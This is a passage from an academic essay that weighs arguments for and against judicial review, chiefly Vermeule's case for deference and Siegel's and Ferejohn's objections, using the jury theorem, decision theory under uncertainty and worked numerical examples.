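Insulation from public pressure makes judges more accurate only where that pressure pushes towards the wrong answer more often than the right one. That is likely when a statute silences a speaker whom most voters dislike, because a guarantee of free speech exists partly to stop majorities from doing this. It is much less clear in a dispute about whether Congress or the President controls an appointment, where voters may have no strong preference. The argument from insulation therefore supports closer review under some clauses than under others,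 as Ely wanted, but gives little support to full review under all of them.

### Siegel's case for courts

Siegel agrees with Vermeule that a defender of judicial review needs institutional reasons, but thinks insulation is only one of them. Under the clear-text rule, someone like the journalist convicted of publishing a true report about an insolvent bank could not ask a court to enforce her freedom of speech. She would have to persuade the voters or Congress.

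An election is a poor way to enforce her right. A single congressional race costs millions of dollars, far more than a lawsuit, and voters choose between candidates on dozens of issues at once. If the ban's sponsor lost his seat, nobody could be sure the ban was the reason, and voters could elect someone like him next time. Members of Congress could vote on the ban directly, but they could also include it in a larger bill that they wanted for other reasons, or ignore her complaint indefinitely. A court, by contrast, has to rule on her particular claim if she brings it properly. Its judges give reasons for the ruling and normally follow it in later cases.

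Vermeule disputes the point about precedent. He argues that legislative settlements might last longer, because Congress must get a new bill through both houses to change a statute, while a court can overrule its own decision whenever a majority of its members want to. Siegel replies that judges feel bound to respect earlier rulings, whereas nobody thinks it improper for a new Congress to repeal an old law just because its membership has changed.

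These features mean that courts will examine complaints that legislators would leave alone, so a court is more likely to catch an invalid statute. They give less reason to expect that it will uphold valid ones, because the bank regulator's opponents have the same right to a hearing as the journalist, and precedent preserves mistaken rulings along with correct ones. The duty to give reasons protects accuracy better, because lawyers and later judges can find errors in a published argument.

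Siegel's strongest point is that officials who make and carry out policy have a motive to read their own powers broadly. Judges have less to gain because they can block a policy but cannot take over running it. His example is the surveillance programme that the Bush administration began after the September 11 attacks. Congress had authorised the President to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. The administration argued that this allowed warrantless electronic surveillance of people inside the United States, even though an earlier statute, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, regulated such surveillance.

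Vermeule recommends that courts accept the executive's reading of unclear statutes without trying to resolve the ambiguity themselves. Judges would therefore have had to accept the administration's argument without considering the usual presumptions that a specific statute prevails over a general one and that Congress does not repeal a statute without saying so, either of which might have led them to reject it. Siegel expects Vermeule to answer that a court might just as easily have blocked surveillance that was needed to prevent an attack. Siegel replies that the executive errs in a predictable direction. If officials regularly claim too much power, a body that can only limit their power will do more good than harm, even if it sometimes limits it wrongly.

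This is a good argument against letting the executive decide what a statute allows, but it applies only partly to judicial review. A court that had rejected the administration's claim would have been enforcing one act of Congress against an overbroad reading of another. When a court reviews an act of Congress, the concern is that legislators may be biased in judging the limits of their own power, but they need the agreement of both houses and usually the President. Judges also have an interest in their own power of review. According to John Ferejohn's *The Lure of Large Numbers* (2010), Vermeule's *Law and the Limits of Reason* (2009) treats the belief that judges make better law than legislatures as a self-serving judicial ideology.

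### The advantage of numbers

Vermeule's book also makes a more general argument for deference, which is that Congress has 535 voting members and the Supreme Court has nine, and a large group can be very accurate even if its members are not. The basis for this is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose the members of a group vote on a question that has a right answer, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently. Then the majority is more likely to be right than the average member, and the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

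With three members who are each right 60 percent of the time, all three are right in about 22 percent of cases and exactly two are right in about 43 percent. The majority is therefore right about 65 percent of the time. For any odd number of members n, each right with probability q, the chance that the majority is right is

Σ C(n, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k members out of n.

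If nine judges are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If the two houses of Congress are treated as a single body of 535 and each legislator is right only 52 percent of the time, the majority is right about 82 percent of the time. At 55 percent, it is right about 99 percent of the time. Legislators who are each right slightly less than 53 percent of the time would match the nine judges. But the theorem also implies that when members are right less than half the time, a larger group does worse. If each legislator is right 48 percent of the time, the majority is right only about 18 percent of the time, which makes it less reliable than a single member chosen at random.

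These figures make a large difference to a judge deciding whether to override the legislature. Suppose a statute is equally likely to be valid or invalid before anyone has examined it. Congress considers its validity and passes it, and a majority of the Supreme Court, judging independently of Congress, then finds it invalid. If the majority in Congress is right 82 percent of the time, the chance that the statute is invalid is about 66 percent, which is enough to strike it down under full review. If the majority in Congress is right 99 percent of the time, the chance is about 8 percent, and the Court should defer unless it thinks wrongly upholding a statute is more than ten times as bad as wrongly striking one down. The accuracy of an individual legislator differs by only three percentage points between the two cases, and no one can measure it that precisely.

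Vermeule doubts that "many minds" arguments, which hold that large groups judge well, are "general or robust", but he thinks they give even less support to lawmaking by judges. He concludes that statutes and constitutional amendments should be the main ways of updating the constitution. He would also give some Supreme Court seats to non-lawyers, because nine people with similar training bring too narrow a range of views.

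### When everyone makes the same mistake

That last proposal concerns the weakest assumption in the calculation, independence. The decision in *Holy Trinity* was unanimous. If the nine justices had judged independently and each been right 70 percent of the time, the chance of all nine being wrong would have been about one in 50,000. If the decision was a mistake, a more natural explanation is that they relied on the same arguments, the same misleading report and, very likely, one another.

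A simple model shows how much this matters. On some questions, all members of a body follow a common cue, such as a persuasive brief, a party leader or the public mood. The cue is right as often as an individual member would be. On the other questions, the members judge independently. The table gives the chance that the majority is right.

| Questions on which everyone follows a common cue | Nine judges, each right 70% | 535 legislators, each right 52% | 535 legislators, each right 55% |
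|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 82% | 99% |
| One in five | 86% | 76% | 90% |
| Half | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| All | 70% | 52% | 55% |

Correlation makes both bodies less accurate, but the legislature loses more accuracy because most of it came from the legislature's size. Once each body follows a common cue on more than about 37 percent of questions, the nine judges do better than even the more accurate legislators. The judges could lose their lead if they follow one another much more than legislators do, and Vermeule's remarks about legal training suggest that they might.

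Voting in blocs can reduce reliability more. If the 535 legislators form eleven blocs of about equal size, and each bloc votes together and is right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 63 percent of the time. With two perfectly disciplined parties, the larger party settles every question, and the legislature is right 55 percent of the time, no more often than one of its members. Likewise, a court on which five of the nine judges always vote together is right 70 percent of the time, no more often than a single judge.

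Ferejohn points out that later versions of the jury theorem still hold with some correlation between votes and some incompetent members. But they require the average member to be competent enough, and shared prejudice can make the average member worse than a coin toss on the questions that bills of rights address. Sunstein, whose book *A Constitution of Many Minds* (2009) Ferejohn reviews together with Vermeule's, would often have judges defer to the elected branches, but not where a law threatens the fundamental rights of a vulnerable minority. The jury theorem gives some support to that exception, because if most voters share a false belief about a minority, a larger legislature will reproduce that belief more reliably.

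### What the members know and what they report

The theorem also assumes that members have information and vote according to it. Ferejohn thinks this is the most serious problem with Vermeule's use of the theorem. Any organisation has to get its members to acquire information and pass it on truthfully, and then has to combine it. Condorcet's mathematics deals only with the last step.

Trial judges have more reason than legislators to acquire information. One legislator among hundreds has little influence on the result and so has little reason to spend a week studying whether a bill is constitutional. A trial judge decides alone, and higher courts leave most of her decisions in place, so her effort is much more likely to affect the result. Judges also have a simpler task than members of Congress, who must serve their constituents as well as the country.

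Even well-informed people who all want the right result may not vote as they privately think. Ferejohn imagines a jury of twelve that must be unanimous to convict. One juror thinks the defendant is innocent. Her vote will change the result only if the other eleven vote for guilt, so she should ask what she would believe if they did. Suppose each juror's private view is right 70 percent of the time, the views are independent, guilt and innocence were equally likely at the outset, and the other eleven vote as they think. If all eleven voted for guilt, the odds of guilt would be about 4,800 to 1 even after counting her own view, so she should vote to convict. But the other jurors can reason in the same way, and if they do, no one can infer from their votes what they thought of the evidence. Ferejohn cites work by the political scientists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showing that truthful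 voting fails in this way under almost any voting rule.

Discussion may not solve the problem. If several jurors argue for guilt, a doubtful juror may reasonably conclude that she has misjudged the case and argue for guilt herself, so the rest never hear why she doubted. A straw vote before the discussion would help, because everyone would have to state a view before hearing anyone else's. Ferejohn proposes this for legislatures and for courts with several judges. It would be easier on a court, where nine people can each state a view, than in a chamber whose members have often already taken public positions.

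He also doubts that all 535 members of Congress consider most questions. The full chambers mainly ratify what committees and party leaders have settled, with small changes. If a committee of 25 effectively decides whether a bill is valid, and each member is right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 69 percent of the time, even if they judge independently. The courts, by comparison, are bigger than they look. Ferejohn counts some 20,000 judges in the United States, and many of them may consider a question before it reaches the Supreme Court. These judges are not independent either, because later judges are supposed to follow the precedents set by earlier ones.

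The executive is the largest branch and employs people with many kinds of expertise. But it is also the most hierarchical, and specialists in an agency often want different things from the superiors they advise. A superior who knows this will discount their advice, which wastes some of the knowledge that made the agency seem reliable.

The calculations above also require all members to answer the same question, and they treat every vote as a considered judgement about the constitution. But legislators mostly vote on whether they want a bill. Someone who votes for a banking bill because it will stop a panic has given no opinion on whether one of its clauses abridges the freedom of speech. The calculations therefore overstate the reliability of Congress far more than that of the Court.

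Ferejohn concludes that an institution's size seldom determines whether courts should defer to it. He thinks judges should often defer, partly for democratic reasons and partly because of how a particular policy came about. They can put more trust in a long-standing programme that Congress, agencies and courts have revisited many times than in a bargain that Congress struck with the President during a crisis. This advice is more useful to a judge than a comparison of institutions' sizes, since she can usually find out how a statute was made. But her estimate of reliability would then differ from statute to statute, which would not support a single threshold for all of them.

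### Evidence about results

All these arguments infer how well an institution performs from the way it works. Data on actual results would be more persuasive. *Repugnant Laws* (2019), by the political scientist Keith Whittington, provides some of the relevant history. Whittington revised earlier lists of the cases in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal statute and added the cases in which it upheld one. He found that the Court has usually acted as an ally of the dominant political coalition and has rarely been able to sustain opposition to what that coalition most wants, though the justices have pursued their own aims within those limits.

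If he is right, the Court is less insulated from politics than its admirers and critics tend to assume. This weakens both the case for judicial review as protection against a determined national majority and the fear that judges will obstruct such a majority for long.

However, such a catalogue cannot show how accurate the Court is, because it does not show which decisions were correct. In the 1,000-statute example, only 31 percent of the 260 strikes under full review were justified. A court would also strike down 260 statutes if 300 were invalid and it caught 240 of them while wrongly striking down 20 valid ones, but then 92 percent of the strikes would be justified. A historian who could not independently tell valid statutes from invalid ones would see the same totals in both cases.

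In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg used statistical comparisons between countries, survey experiments and case studies to test more directly whether governments respect a right more once it is in the constitution. They generally found little improvement for rights that people exercise as individuals, such as free speech and freedom from torture. They found more improvement for rights that people exercise through organisations, such as the rights to practise a religion, join a union or form a political party. Their explanation is that churches, unions and parties have the means and the motive to defend these rights, while scattered individuals find it hard to act together.

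This is awkward for Siegel, whose case for courts depends on their willingness to hear individuals who have no political support. Yet it is only indirect evidence about judicial review, because Chilton and Versteeg mainly compare having a right in the constitution with not having it, and a written right may do little where courts are weak. Countries that adopt a right may also differ from others in ways that affect how their governments behave. Even a finding that courts made governments respect rights more would not account for the valid laws that courts had struck down.

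Disagreement among judges gives some information about their accuracy even when no one knows the right answers. When the Supreme Court divides five to four over whether a statute is valid, at least four of the nine justices must be wrong. Their average accuracy in such cases is therefore at most 56 percent, far below the 70 percent in the earlier calculation. The Court's closest cases are unusually hard, so this limit does not apply to its work as a whole. But in these cases the choice between full review and the clear-mistake rule is also likely to change the result.

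### Posner's objection

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, raised the problem of evidence as soon as Sunstein and Vermeule published *Interpretation and Institutions*. In *Reply*, Posner (2003) agreed that interpreters should consider institutions and consequences, but he thought the point obvious and denied that earlier scholars had neglected it. He added that the article offered "no feasible suggestions" for studying the question better than earlier scholars had. He also saw a tension in the article because it demanded rigorous evidence but praised formalism, meaning close adherence to the text, without such evidence.

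Sunstein and Vermeule answered that the disagreement was "more rhetorical than real". They wrote that they had set out to show that the choice between formalism and its rivals depends on facts about institutions, not to defend formalism, although Vermeule did favour more of it. They had also identified some of the facts that researchers could look for. They thought the study of interpretation was still at an early stage, and were confident that lawyers would know "a great deal more in twenty years".

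Those twenty years ended in 2023. Their confidence was reasonable for some of the systemic effects they had in mind. Researchers can count how often a legislature amends a statute after a court has enforced it to the letter, as in their food colouring example, and agree on the count. Posner's objection is stronger against estimates of accuracy. To calculate how often the Supreme Court wrongly strikes down statutes under the equal protection clause, a researcher would first have to decide what the clause requires, and originalists and followers of Dworkin would disagree about that.

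## Choosing a rule when the error rates are unknown

Constitutional theorists may never agree on which rulings were mistakes, but judges still have to decide cases. In *Judging Under Uncertainty*, Vermeule argued that if nobody knows how often courts go wrong, and nobody is likely to find out, judges should follow the clear-text rule, under which courts enforce clear and specific constitutional provisions and leave the rest to legislatures.

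Vermeule first developed this approach for ordinary statutes. In *Interpretive Choice* (2000), he argued that judges cannot learn, without excessive effort or expense, many of the facts they would need to choose a method of reading statutes, so they should use decision theorists' techniques for choosing in ignorance. He concluded that judges should ignore legislative history, never overrule a precedent about what a statute means, and pick between competing maxims of interpretation instead of debating which is better. His later book extends this reasoning to the constitution. In *Supreme downsizing*, an article about his work, Vermeule says "That's not my issue" of the complaint that judicial review is undemocratic, and the book's argument does not rest on it.

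### The steps of the argument

A court that can strike down statutes will sometimes use the power well and sometimes badly, and anyone who defends the power has to defend all the decisions it produces. Admirers of judicial review point to *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Supreme Court held racial segregation in public schools unconstitutional. As Siegel reports, Vermeule answers that for every *Brown* there is a *Dred Scott*, and that a society cannot have the good rulings without the bad ones.

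Vermeule then claims that nobody can measure the net value of that whole run of rulings with reasonable effort. A researcher would have to decide which rulings were right, allow for everything else that affects how well a country is governed, and compare decades under one regime with decades under another, without being able to run an experiment. In his 2002 article, Vermeule added that courts and legislatures react to each other in ways that are hard to predict. Other countries' experience helps only a little, because a critic can nearly always find some difference between the countries that might explain the result.

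In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the chances are known, from uncertainty, where there is no basis for calculating them. A judge who faced only risk could use the threshold formula. Vermeule thinks judges face uncertainty in Knight's sense and lack even reasonable estimates to put into the formula.

He then turns to the principle of insufficient reason, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace and other early writers on probability. Under this principle, a person who has no reason to favour any of several possibilities treats them as equally likely. A judge who has no reason to think that review does more good than harm, or the reverse, can therefore assume that the unknown benefits and harms cancel.

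Some burdens of review remain, and Vermeule thinks judges are well placed to gauge them because they see litigation every day. Lawyers have to research and argue constitutional claims, and judges have to decide them, which under originalism requires extensive historical research. People also cannot simply rely on a statute when planning their affairs, because a court may later refuse to enforce it.

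The argument can be put in the terms used earlier. Let n be the number of invalid statutes that courts would strike down under open-ended clauses such as "the freedom of speech", and m the number of valid ones. U is again the loss from a wrongful uphold, which a correct strike prevents, and S the loss from a wrongful strike. Let K be the total cost of litigation, decision and legal uncertainty. Review under these clauses is worthwhile only if

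nU − mS > K

In the example of 1,000 statutes, the clear-mistake rule produced 40 correct strikes and 18 wrongful ones. Vermeule argues that nobody has such figures for a real court. If the judge treats nU and mS as equal, the left-hand side is zero, and any positive K is enough reason to reject review.

This reasoning would also abolish judicial review under clear provisions unless they differ in some way. Vermeule observes, in discussing statutes, that all schools of interpretation regard clear and specific text as the best single source of meaning. That gives some reason to expect courts to apply such text correctly, and applying it takes little research. Both points would also justify enforcing a clear constitutional provision.

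The resulting rule leaves equal protection to legislators, so it would have left them to decide whether to end the segregation that the Court struck down in *Brown*. Vermeule accepts this and holds that the Court was wrong to decide *Brown* as it did, a position that Goradia (2025), in *From First-Best to Least-Worst*, calls "jarring". Vermeule objects to the method that produced the decision, because in his view a judge in 1954 could not have known that she was writing a *Brown* and not another *Dred Scott*.

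### Settling for good enough

Vermeule aims to do more than save money, since a court could save more by deciding every case by coin flip. He also relies on satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A person selling a house satisfices if she sets a price in advance and accepts the first offer that reaches it. She may miss a better offer, but she doesn't have to wait for one that may never come.

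In the chapters on statutes, the good-enough option is for the judge to apply clear text and, where the text is unclear, to accept the reading of the agency that administers the statute. Other methods might do better, but the judge does not use them because they have certain drawbacks and only uncertain benefits.

The constitutional version depends on a similar assurance that a country can leave most rights to its legislature and still be tolerably governed. Vermeule points out that other liberal democracies survive without judicial review, so ending it need not lead to tyranny. The Dutch constitution, for instance, bars courts from ruling on whether acts of parliament are constitutional. But Dutch courts may refuse to apply an act that conflicts with a binding human-rights treaty, so even there the courts give rights some protection.

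The survival of these countries shows that a democracy without judicial review need not become oppressive. It is much weaker evidence of how likely oppression would be in the United States, and Vermeule's own warning about comparisons between countries applies here too. A country can also be far from tyranny and still treat a minority badly for generations, as the American states that segregated their schools did. Whether that outcome is good enough depends on the minimum the judge sets.

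Vermeule had noticed this difficulty in 2002, when he discussed the legal scholar David Strauss, who defended judicial review on the ground that it works well enough and that reopening the question would be too burdensome and risky. Strauss's argument is also satisficing, but it favours keeping review. Vermeule observed that everything then depends on what "well enough" means, and said that consequentialism could not settle that question.

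Vermeule's example was *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938). For almost a century, under *Swift v. Tyson* (1842), federal courts had applied their own general common law in many disputes between citizens of different states, so litigants could gain an advantage by getting into federal rather than state court. When the Supreme Court abandoned this system in *Erie*, nobody could show that the new one would be better, because litigants might start shopping among the states instead. But notorious abuses had persuaded many people that the old system was no longer good enough, and the justices took what he calls a leap of faith. He expected judicial review to survive until a string of equally conspicuous blunders provoked a similar leap.

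Satisficing gives better guidance when it is fairly obvious what counts as good enough and searching for something better takes a lot of time and effort. According to Vermeule, in *Three Strategies of Interpretation*, satisficing is reasonable in legal interpretation when the stakes are either very low or very high. When they are in between, the judge should look for the best option, taking into account the time and effort of looking. The low-stakes case is easy to accept, since it makes little sense to debate at length whether a statute that does not mention foreign countries applies abroad if a court can pick a default and let Congress change it.

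High stakes are more troublesome because they can make the search for the best answer hopelessly complicated, which is a reason to stop early, but also make it worse to stop at the wrong answer. Planners in other fields who face this problem sometimes look for a policy that does acceptably well across a wide range of possible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine this norm, which they call robust satisficing, in *Tough enough?*. A judge who adopted it would ask how each rule performs with fair and prejudiced legislatures, and with careful and reckless courts. The clear-text rule would probably do acceptably with a fair legislature, whatever the courts were like, but it would do badly with a prejudiced one. The judge could therefore call the rule robust only by ruling out a prejudiced legislature.

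### Treating the unknown as zero

The decisive step in the argument is to go from "nobody knows the net value of review" to "treat the net value as zero". An old objection to the principle of insufficient reason is that the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities, and the principle does not show which division to use. If a judge lists "review does more good than harm" and "review does more harm than good", each gets a probability of one half. If she lists "much good", "a little good" and "harm", good outcomes get two thirds. Splitting the harmful outcomes instead would give harm two thirds.

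The same problem arises when she applies the principle to the quantities behind the net value. Suppose wrongful strikes and wrongful upholds are equally bad, and the judge knows nothing about what share of statutes are invalid or what shares of the invalid and valid ones a court would strike down. If she treats every value of each share as equally likely, then among 1,000 statutes she expects 250 correct strikes and 250 wrongful ones, which cancel exactly, as Vermeule's argument requires.

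Now suppose she also believes that a court is more likely to strike down an invalid statute than a valid one. Averaged over the possibilities that remain, the court strikes down two thirds of invalid statutes and one third of valid ones. She should then expect it to strike down about 333 invalid statutes and 167 valid ones, so review does considerable good. But if she also believes that only one statute in ten is invalid, she should expect it to strike down about 67 invalid statutes and 300 valid ones, so review does considerable harm.

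Neither belief is based on measurement, but many lawyers would accept both. The answer is therefore zero only for a judge who has no opinion about courts or legislatures. If she has even a weak opinion, the answer is positive or negative depending on what that opinion is.

Siegel similarly objects that Vermeule's cancelling works only if there is no reason at all to expect benefits from the methods he rejects. If judges who use a method go wrong in 40 percent of cases and do better in the other 60 percent, the benefits and harms no longer cancel. A defender of the method therefore needs only some reason to think its value is positive, even if she doesn't know the exact value.

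Siegel finds such reasons in the way courts work. For statutes, one reason is that a court sees a law when someone applies it to a real case, and an absurd result may then be obvious even though no legislator foresaw it. For constitutional cases, he relies on features such as the citizen's right to a ruling and the judge's duty to give reasons. Siegel's list makes it hard to maintain Vermeule's repeated claim that there is "no particular reason" to think courts have an advantage.

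Siegel's reply refutes the claim that the net benefit must be zero, but it does not show that review is worth its cost. If his 60 percent is the share of strikes that are correct, and the two errors are equally bad, then 100 strikes include 60 correct and 40 wrongful ones. The net gain equals the harm of 20 wrongful strikes, or a fifth of the harm of one wrongful strike for each statute struck down. If courts hear ten challenges for every statute they strike down, review is worthwhile only if the average challenge costs less than a fiftieth of the harm of a wrongful strike. That seems likely where the statute silences a newspaper and less likely where it sets a filing deadline. Siegel accepts that the costs must still be compared with the benefits, and says only that the benefits may be larger.

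Even if benefit and harm are equally likely, they may not be equally large. If half of all strikes are correct, the expected gain from each is (U − S)/2, which is zero only if a wrongful uphold is as bad as a wrongful strike. Two famous cases, *Brown* and *Dred Scott*, cannot establish that correct and wrongful strikes are equally common or equally weighty. Vermeule could reply that the judge does not know the sizes of the benefits and harms either, and should treat them as cancelling out too. That would be a reasonable answer about a ruling's practical consequences. It is less convincing about the moral weights that Fallon and Waldron dispute, because both give reasons for their views, and a judge who finds one of them more persuasive has a reason to favour one side.

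In 2002, Vermeule warned against assuming that a court's overly strict rulings and its overly lax ones cancel out. A court that made equal numbers of errors in both directions would be far worse than one that made none, because citizens suffer from both. This is consistent with the later argument, which weighs the laws a court rightly strikes down against those it wrongly strikes down. But a court with a net value of zero might still do great good and great harm to different people, and the good it does for others does not compensate a person whose rights it failed to protect.

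Zero is a precise estimate of the net value of review, and with that estimate a single dollar of cost can decide between review and deference. A judge who has no idea of the value might instead say that it lies somewhere between a loss of 100 and a gain of 100. A known cost of 5 shifts that range to between a loss of 105 and a gain of 95, and she still cannot say whether review is better than deference. On one view, either choice is permissible so long as no alternative does better across the whole range. Known costs then decide the question only when they are large relative to her uncertainty.

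Vermeule came close to accepting this. He wrote, as Siegel notes, that the principle of insufficient reason is most plausible when the deciding consideration is "of the same order of importance as the discarded imponderables". That condition can hold for legislative history, where lawyers' fees may matter as much as a slight gain or loss in accuracy over many routine cases. The condition is much harder to meet when the imponderables include whether a state may segregate its schools. The decision-theoretic argument is therefore stronger for the ordinary statutes Vermeule began with than for the parts of the constitution where his conclusion is most striking.

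### How well anyone knows the costs

The other half of the argument depends on costs that judges supposedly do know. Vermeule calls the cost of researching legislative history "enormous", but Siegel points out that he never measures it. Vermeule relies mainly on other scholars who agree that the cost is high, but he dismisses their belief that the benefits justify it as too ambitious empirically.

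The available estimates are personal impressions. Scalia recalled that when he ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, his staff spent 60 percent of its time on legislative history. Siegel, who had spent five and a half years as a law clerk and government lawyer, did not remember the work as a great burden compared with the rest of litigation. Members of the British House of Lords disagreed with each other about the same question in *Pepper v. Hart* (1993), which let courts consult parliamentary debates in limited circumstances. The Lord Chancellor feared an immense increase in the cost of litigation, while the judge who wrote the leading opinion expected an insignificant one.

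Whatever the total, a stricter rule would not save all of it. Most litigation is about disputed facts, which parties would still have to prove. They would also still argue over whether a text is clear. In *Zuni Public School District v. Department of Education* (2007), five Supreme Court justices thought the statute left room for the agency's reading, while four thought the statute too clear to allow it. The dispute over whether "all Crimes" includes petty offences suggests that the constitutional version of the rule would invite similar arguments.

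A rule that saves courts work can also create work elsewhere. Under the Communications Act, the Federal Communications Commission had to hold a hearing before it finally refused a broadcasting licence. In *United States v. Storer Broadcasting* (1956), the Supreme Court let the commission refuse without a hearing when an application plainly failed to satisfy its rules. Siegel argues that if the Court had simply applied the text, the commission might have had to hold hundreds of pointless hearings a year. From such cases he concludes that the principle of insufficient reason is a "double-edged sword". If unknown quantities cancel, so do the unknown changes in costs that Vermeule's rule would cause throughout the legal system, and the known saving he relies on may disappear.

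Vermeule can reply that judges at least know the clear-text rule would save them time, since they would do less research. That is probably true, but the rule's effect on legal uncertainty, which he also counts against review, is less obvious. A journalist could rely on today's statute without worrying that a court might strike it down, but she would have to worry that the next Congress might restrict her freedom of speech.

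Goradia presses this objection in a defence of judicial review of government agencies, arguing that deference reduces neither uncertainty nor the net cost of decisions. He imagines a department in New South Wales that sends the lowest-scoring pupils, most of them Indigenous, to smaller and poorer schools. A statute forbids government schools to refuse a child admission because of race, and the department says it allocated pupils only by test results. On Vermeule's approach, a court would accept the department's reading. Goradia would have the court decide for itself because officials have a motive to read their own powers broadly, which is much the same reason Siegel gave in the surveillance case. Like that case, his example supports review of an agency's reading of a statute more than review of the statute itself.

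The choice of which costs to count as known can also reverse the conclusion. In 2002, Vermeule applied the principle of insufficient reason to judicial review and concluded that a cautious reformer would leave it in place, because switching to legislative supremacy clearly had a cost and nothing else could be estimated. He worried that legislators who were used to relying on the courts might behave badly for some time after the courts withdrew. Four years later, he treated the costs of litigation and legal uncertainty as the known ones, and the same principle favoured giving up most judicial review.

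The two results are compatible if switching causes a one-time loss while litigation causes a loss every year. If the loss from switching equals twenty years of losses from litigation, a country that expects its constitution to last for centuries should still switch. But that calculation requires estimating both losses, and the loss from switching includes the harm legislators might do in the meantime, which is as hard to estimate as any quantity Vermeule cancels.

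### Planning for the worst

A judge who distrusts the principle of insufficient reason could instead use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule, and John Rawls made it famous in political philosophy. Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their place in society, and argued that they should guard against the worst place. John Harsanyi imagined a similar choice but had people treat every place as equally likely, and concluded that they would maximise average welfare.

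The fact that an unchecked tyrannical legislature looks like the worst possible outcome isn't enough to show that maximin favours judicial review, as the invented losses below illustrate. They leave out the ordinary costs of litigation. "Defer" means that courts leave open-ended clauses to the legislature, and "review" means that courts enforce those clauses.

| Situation | Loss if courts defer | Loss if courts review |
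|---|---|---|
| Fair legislature, good courts | 10 | 5 |
| Fair legislature, bad courts | 10 | 60 |
| Abusive legislature, good courts | 100 | 35 |
| Abusive legislature, bad courts | 100 | 120 |

The largest loss is 100 under deference and 120 under review, so maximin favours deference. The loss of 120 occurs when both institutions are bad, because the courts then fail to stop an abusive legislature and also strike down useful laws. If the judge thinks the two institutions will never fail together, she can delete the last row. The largest loss under review is then 60, and maximin favours review.

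Review therefore insures against tyranny only if courts are likely to work when the legislature does not. Vermeule doubts that they would. *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, a chapter of his book *The Constitution of Risk* (2014), discusses the American rule that government may not ban speech to preserve public order unless the speaker intends to produce imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. Some defenders of this rule want it to be strict so that courts will still enforce it during a panic. Vermeule replies that judges have relaxed the rule when they have seen a grave threat, because they share the public's fears and know that they may be wrong about the danger. If he is right, the last row of the table is a serious possibility. Still, courts don't have to resist every panic to be useful, and a judge who thinks they would resist some will put the loss in that row below 120.

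Other rules for choosing in ignorance give different answers with the same figures. The principle of insufficient reason treats the situations as equally likely, which gives both options an average loss of 55. Adding any cost of litigation then favours deference, which is a simplified version of Vermeule's argument. Under minimax regret, the judge compares each option with the best option in each situation and chooses the one whose largest shortfall is smaller. Deference falls short by 65 if the legislature is abusive and the courts are good, while review never falls short by more than 50, so she chooses review.

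Vermeule (2017), in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, argues that a rational person need not use maximin under uncertainty. He discusses a decision about whether to list a species of lizard as threatened, at a time when no one had any sound way of estimating how many there were. Courts sometimes assume that an agency in this position must plan for the worst. But the agency can also give some weight to the best case, using a number α that expresses how pessimistic it is. If α is the weight on the worst case and 1 − α the weight on the best, the expected losses in the table above are

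Defer: 100α + 10(1 − α)

Review: 120α + 5(1 − α)

Deference is better than review if α is above 0.2 and worse if it is below. Vermeule holds that the choice of α is unavoidably somewhat arbitrary, and that courts should leave it to agencies since someone must make it. He also denies that more research will always help, since its value may itself be unknown.

This later argument weakens the earlier one. If several degrees of pessimism are rational, a judge can rationally either keep judicial review or give it up. Vermeule could still recommend the clear-text rule as a reasonable policy, but he could not say that uncertainty requires it. His case for leaving the choice to agencies is also hard to apply here, because Congress gives agencies their powers, whereas the question here is whether courts should police the limits of Congress's own power.

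*Optimizing Constitutionalism* also makes a more general objection to precautions. Opponents of a strong national government wanted the American constitution to forbid standing armies in peacetime, so that no ruler could use one against the people. Alexander Hamilton answered that a country without an army would invite invasion. The invaders would seize property and destroy liberty, so the ban would risk both a new harm and the one it was meant to prevent. Vermeule concludes from such exchanges that constitution-makers should weigh the risks on every side and accept some abuse of power in order to have a useful government.

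Some people accept that lesson in theory but still want precautions in practice, because officials predictably underestimate certain dangers. Vermeule replies that there are biases on every side, so a precaution against one may aggravate another. His reply also applies to deference. If the clear-text rule is a precaution against overconfident judges, its defenders have to consider what overconfident legislators will do once judges stop enforcing most of the Bill of Rights.

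Vermeule's purpose in weighing every risk is only to remove one-sided arguments from the debate, though the approach sounds like a return to the calculation he had said judges cannot perform. A judge can use it to reject both "courts must stand ready in case of tyranny" and "courts must stand back in case of another *Dred Scott*" as complete arguments, but it does not give her a rule.

### A burden of proof

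Vermeule's argument can be read more weakly, as a claim about who has to produce evidence rather than as proof that judicial review has no net value. Leal (2024), in *A utilidade do argumento das "capacidades institucionais"*, defends this reading of the work of Sunstein and Vermeule. He takes seriously the complaint that nobody has the information their approach demands, but thinks the approach can still be useful because it encourages institutions to learn over time and puts the burden of proof on those who want an institution to behave in a certain way. He finds it most helpful in supporting deference to regulators whose decisions have solid technical backing.

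In 2002, Vermeule objected to scholars using burdens of proof in this way. Richard Posner had written that Waldron and other sceptics had not proved that judicial review was a bad idea, and Vermeule asked whether Posner had proved that it was a good one. Courts have practical reasons for using burdens of proof, since they must reach a decision and need some way to allocate the risk of error, but Vermeule thought scholars mostly use them to close down an argument.

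Like a court deciding a case, and unlike a scholar, a judge choosing a rule has to act even if the evidence is poor. She may therefore need a burden of proof, but she also needs a reason for placing it on one side. The cost of litigation is a reason to place it on those who want more judicial review, while the cost and danger of changing a settled system are a reason to place it on those who want courts to stop reviewing legislation. These reasons conflict in the United States, where judicial review is the settled practice.

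Brazilian experience shows how a judge can place the burden of proof on one side and then rule without asking whether that side could meet it. In a 2019 case, Luiz Fux, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, cited Vermeule for the view that courts are not the best authority to decide questions with many complex effects. According to Leal, a common criticism of such references is that Brazilian judges tend to invoke institutional capacity and then defer without comparing the institutions involved.

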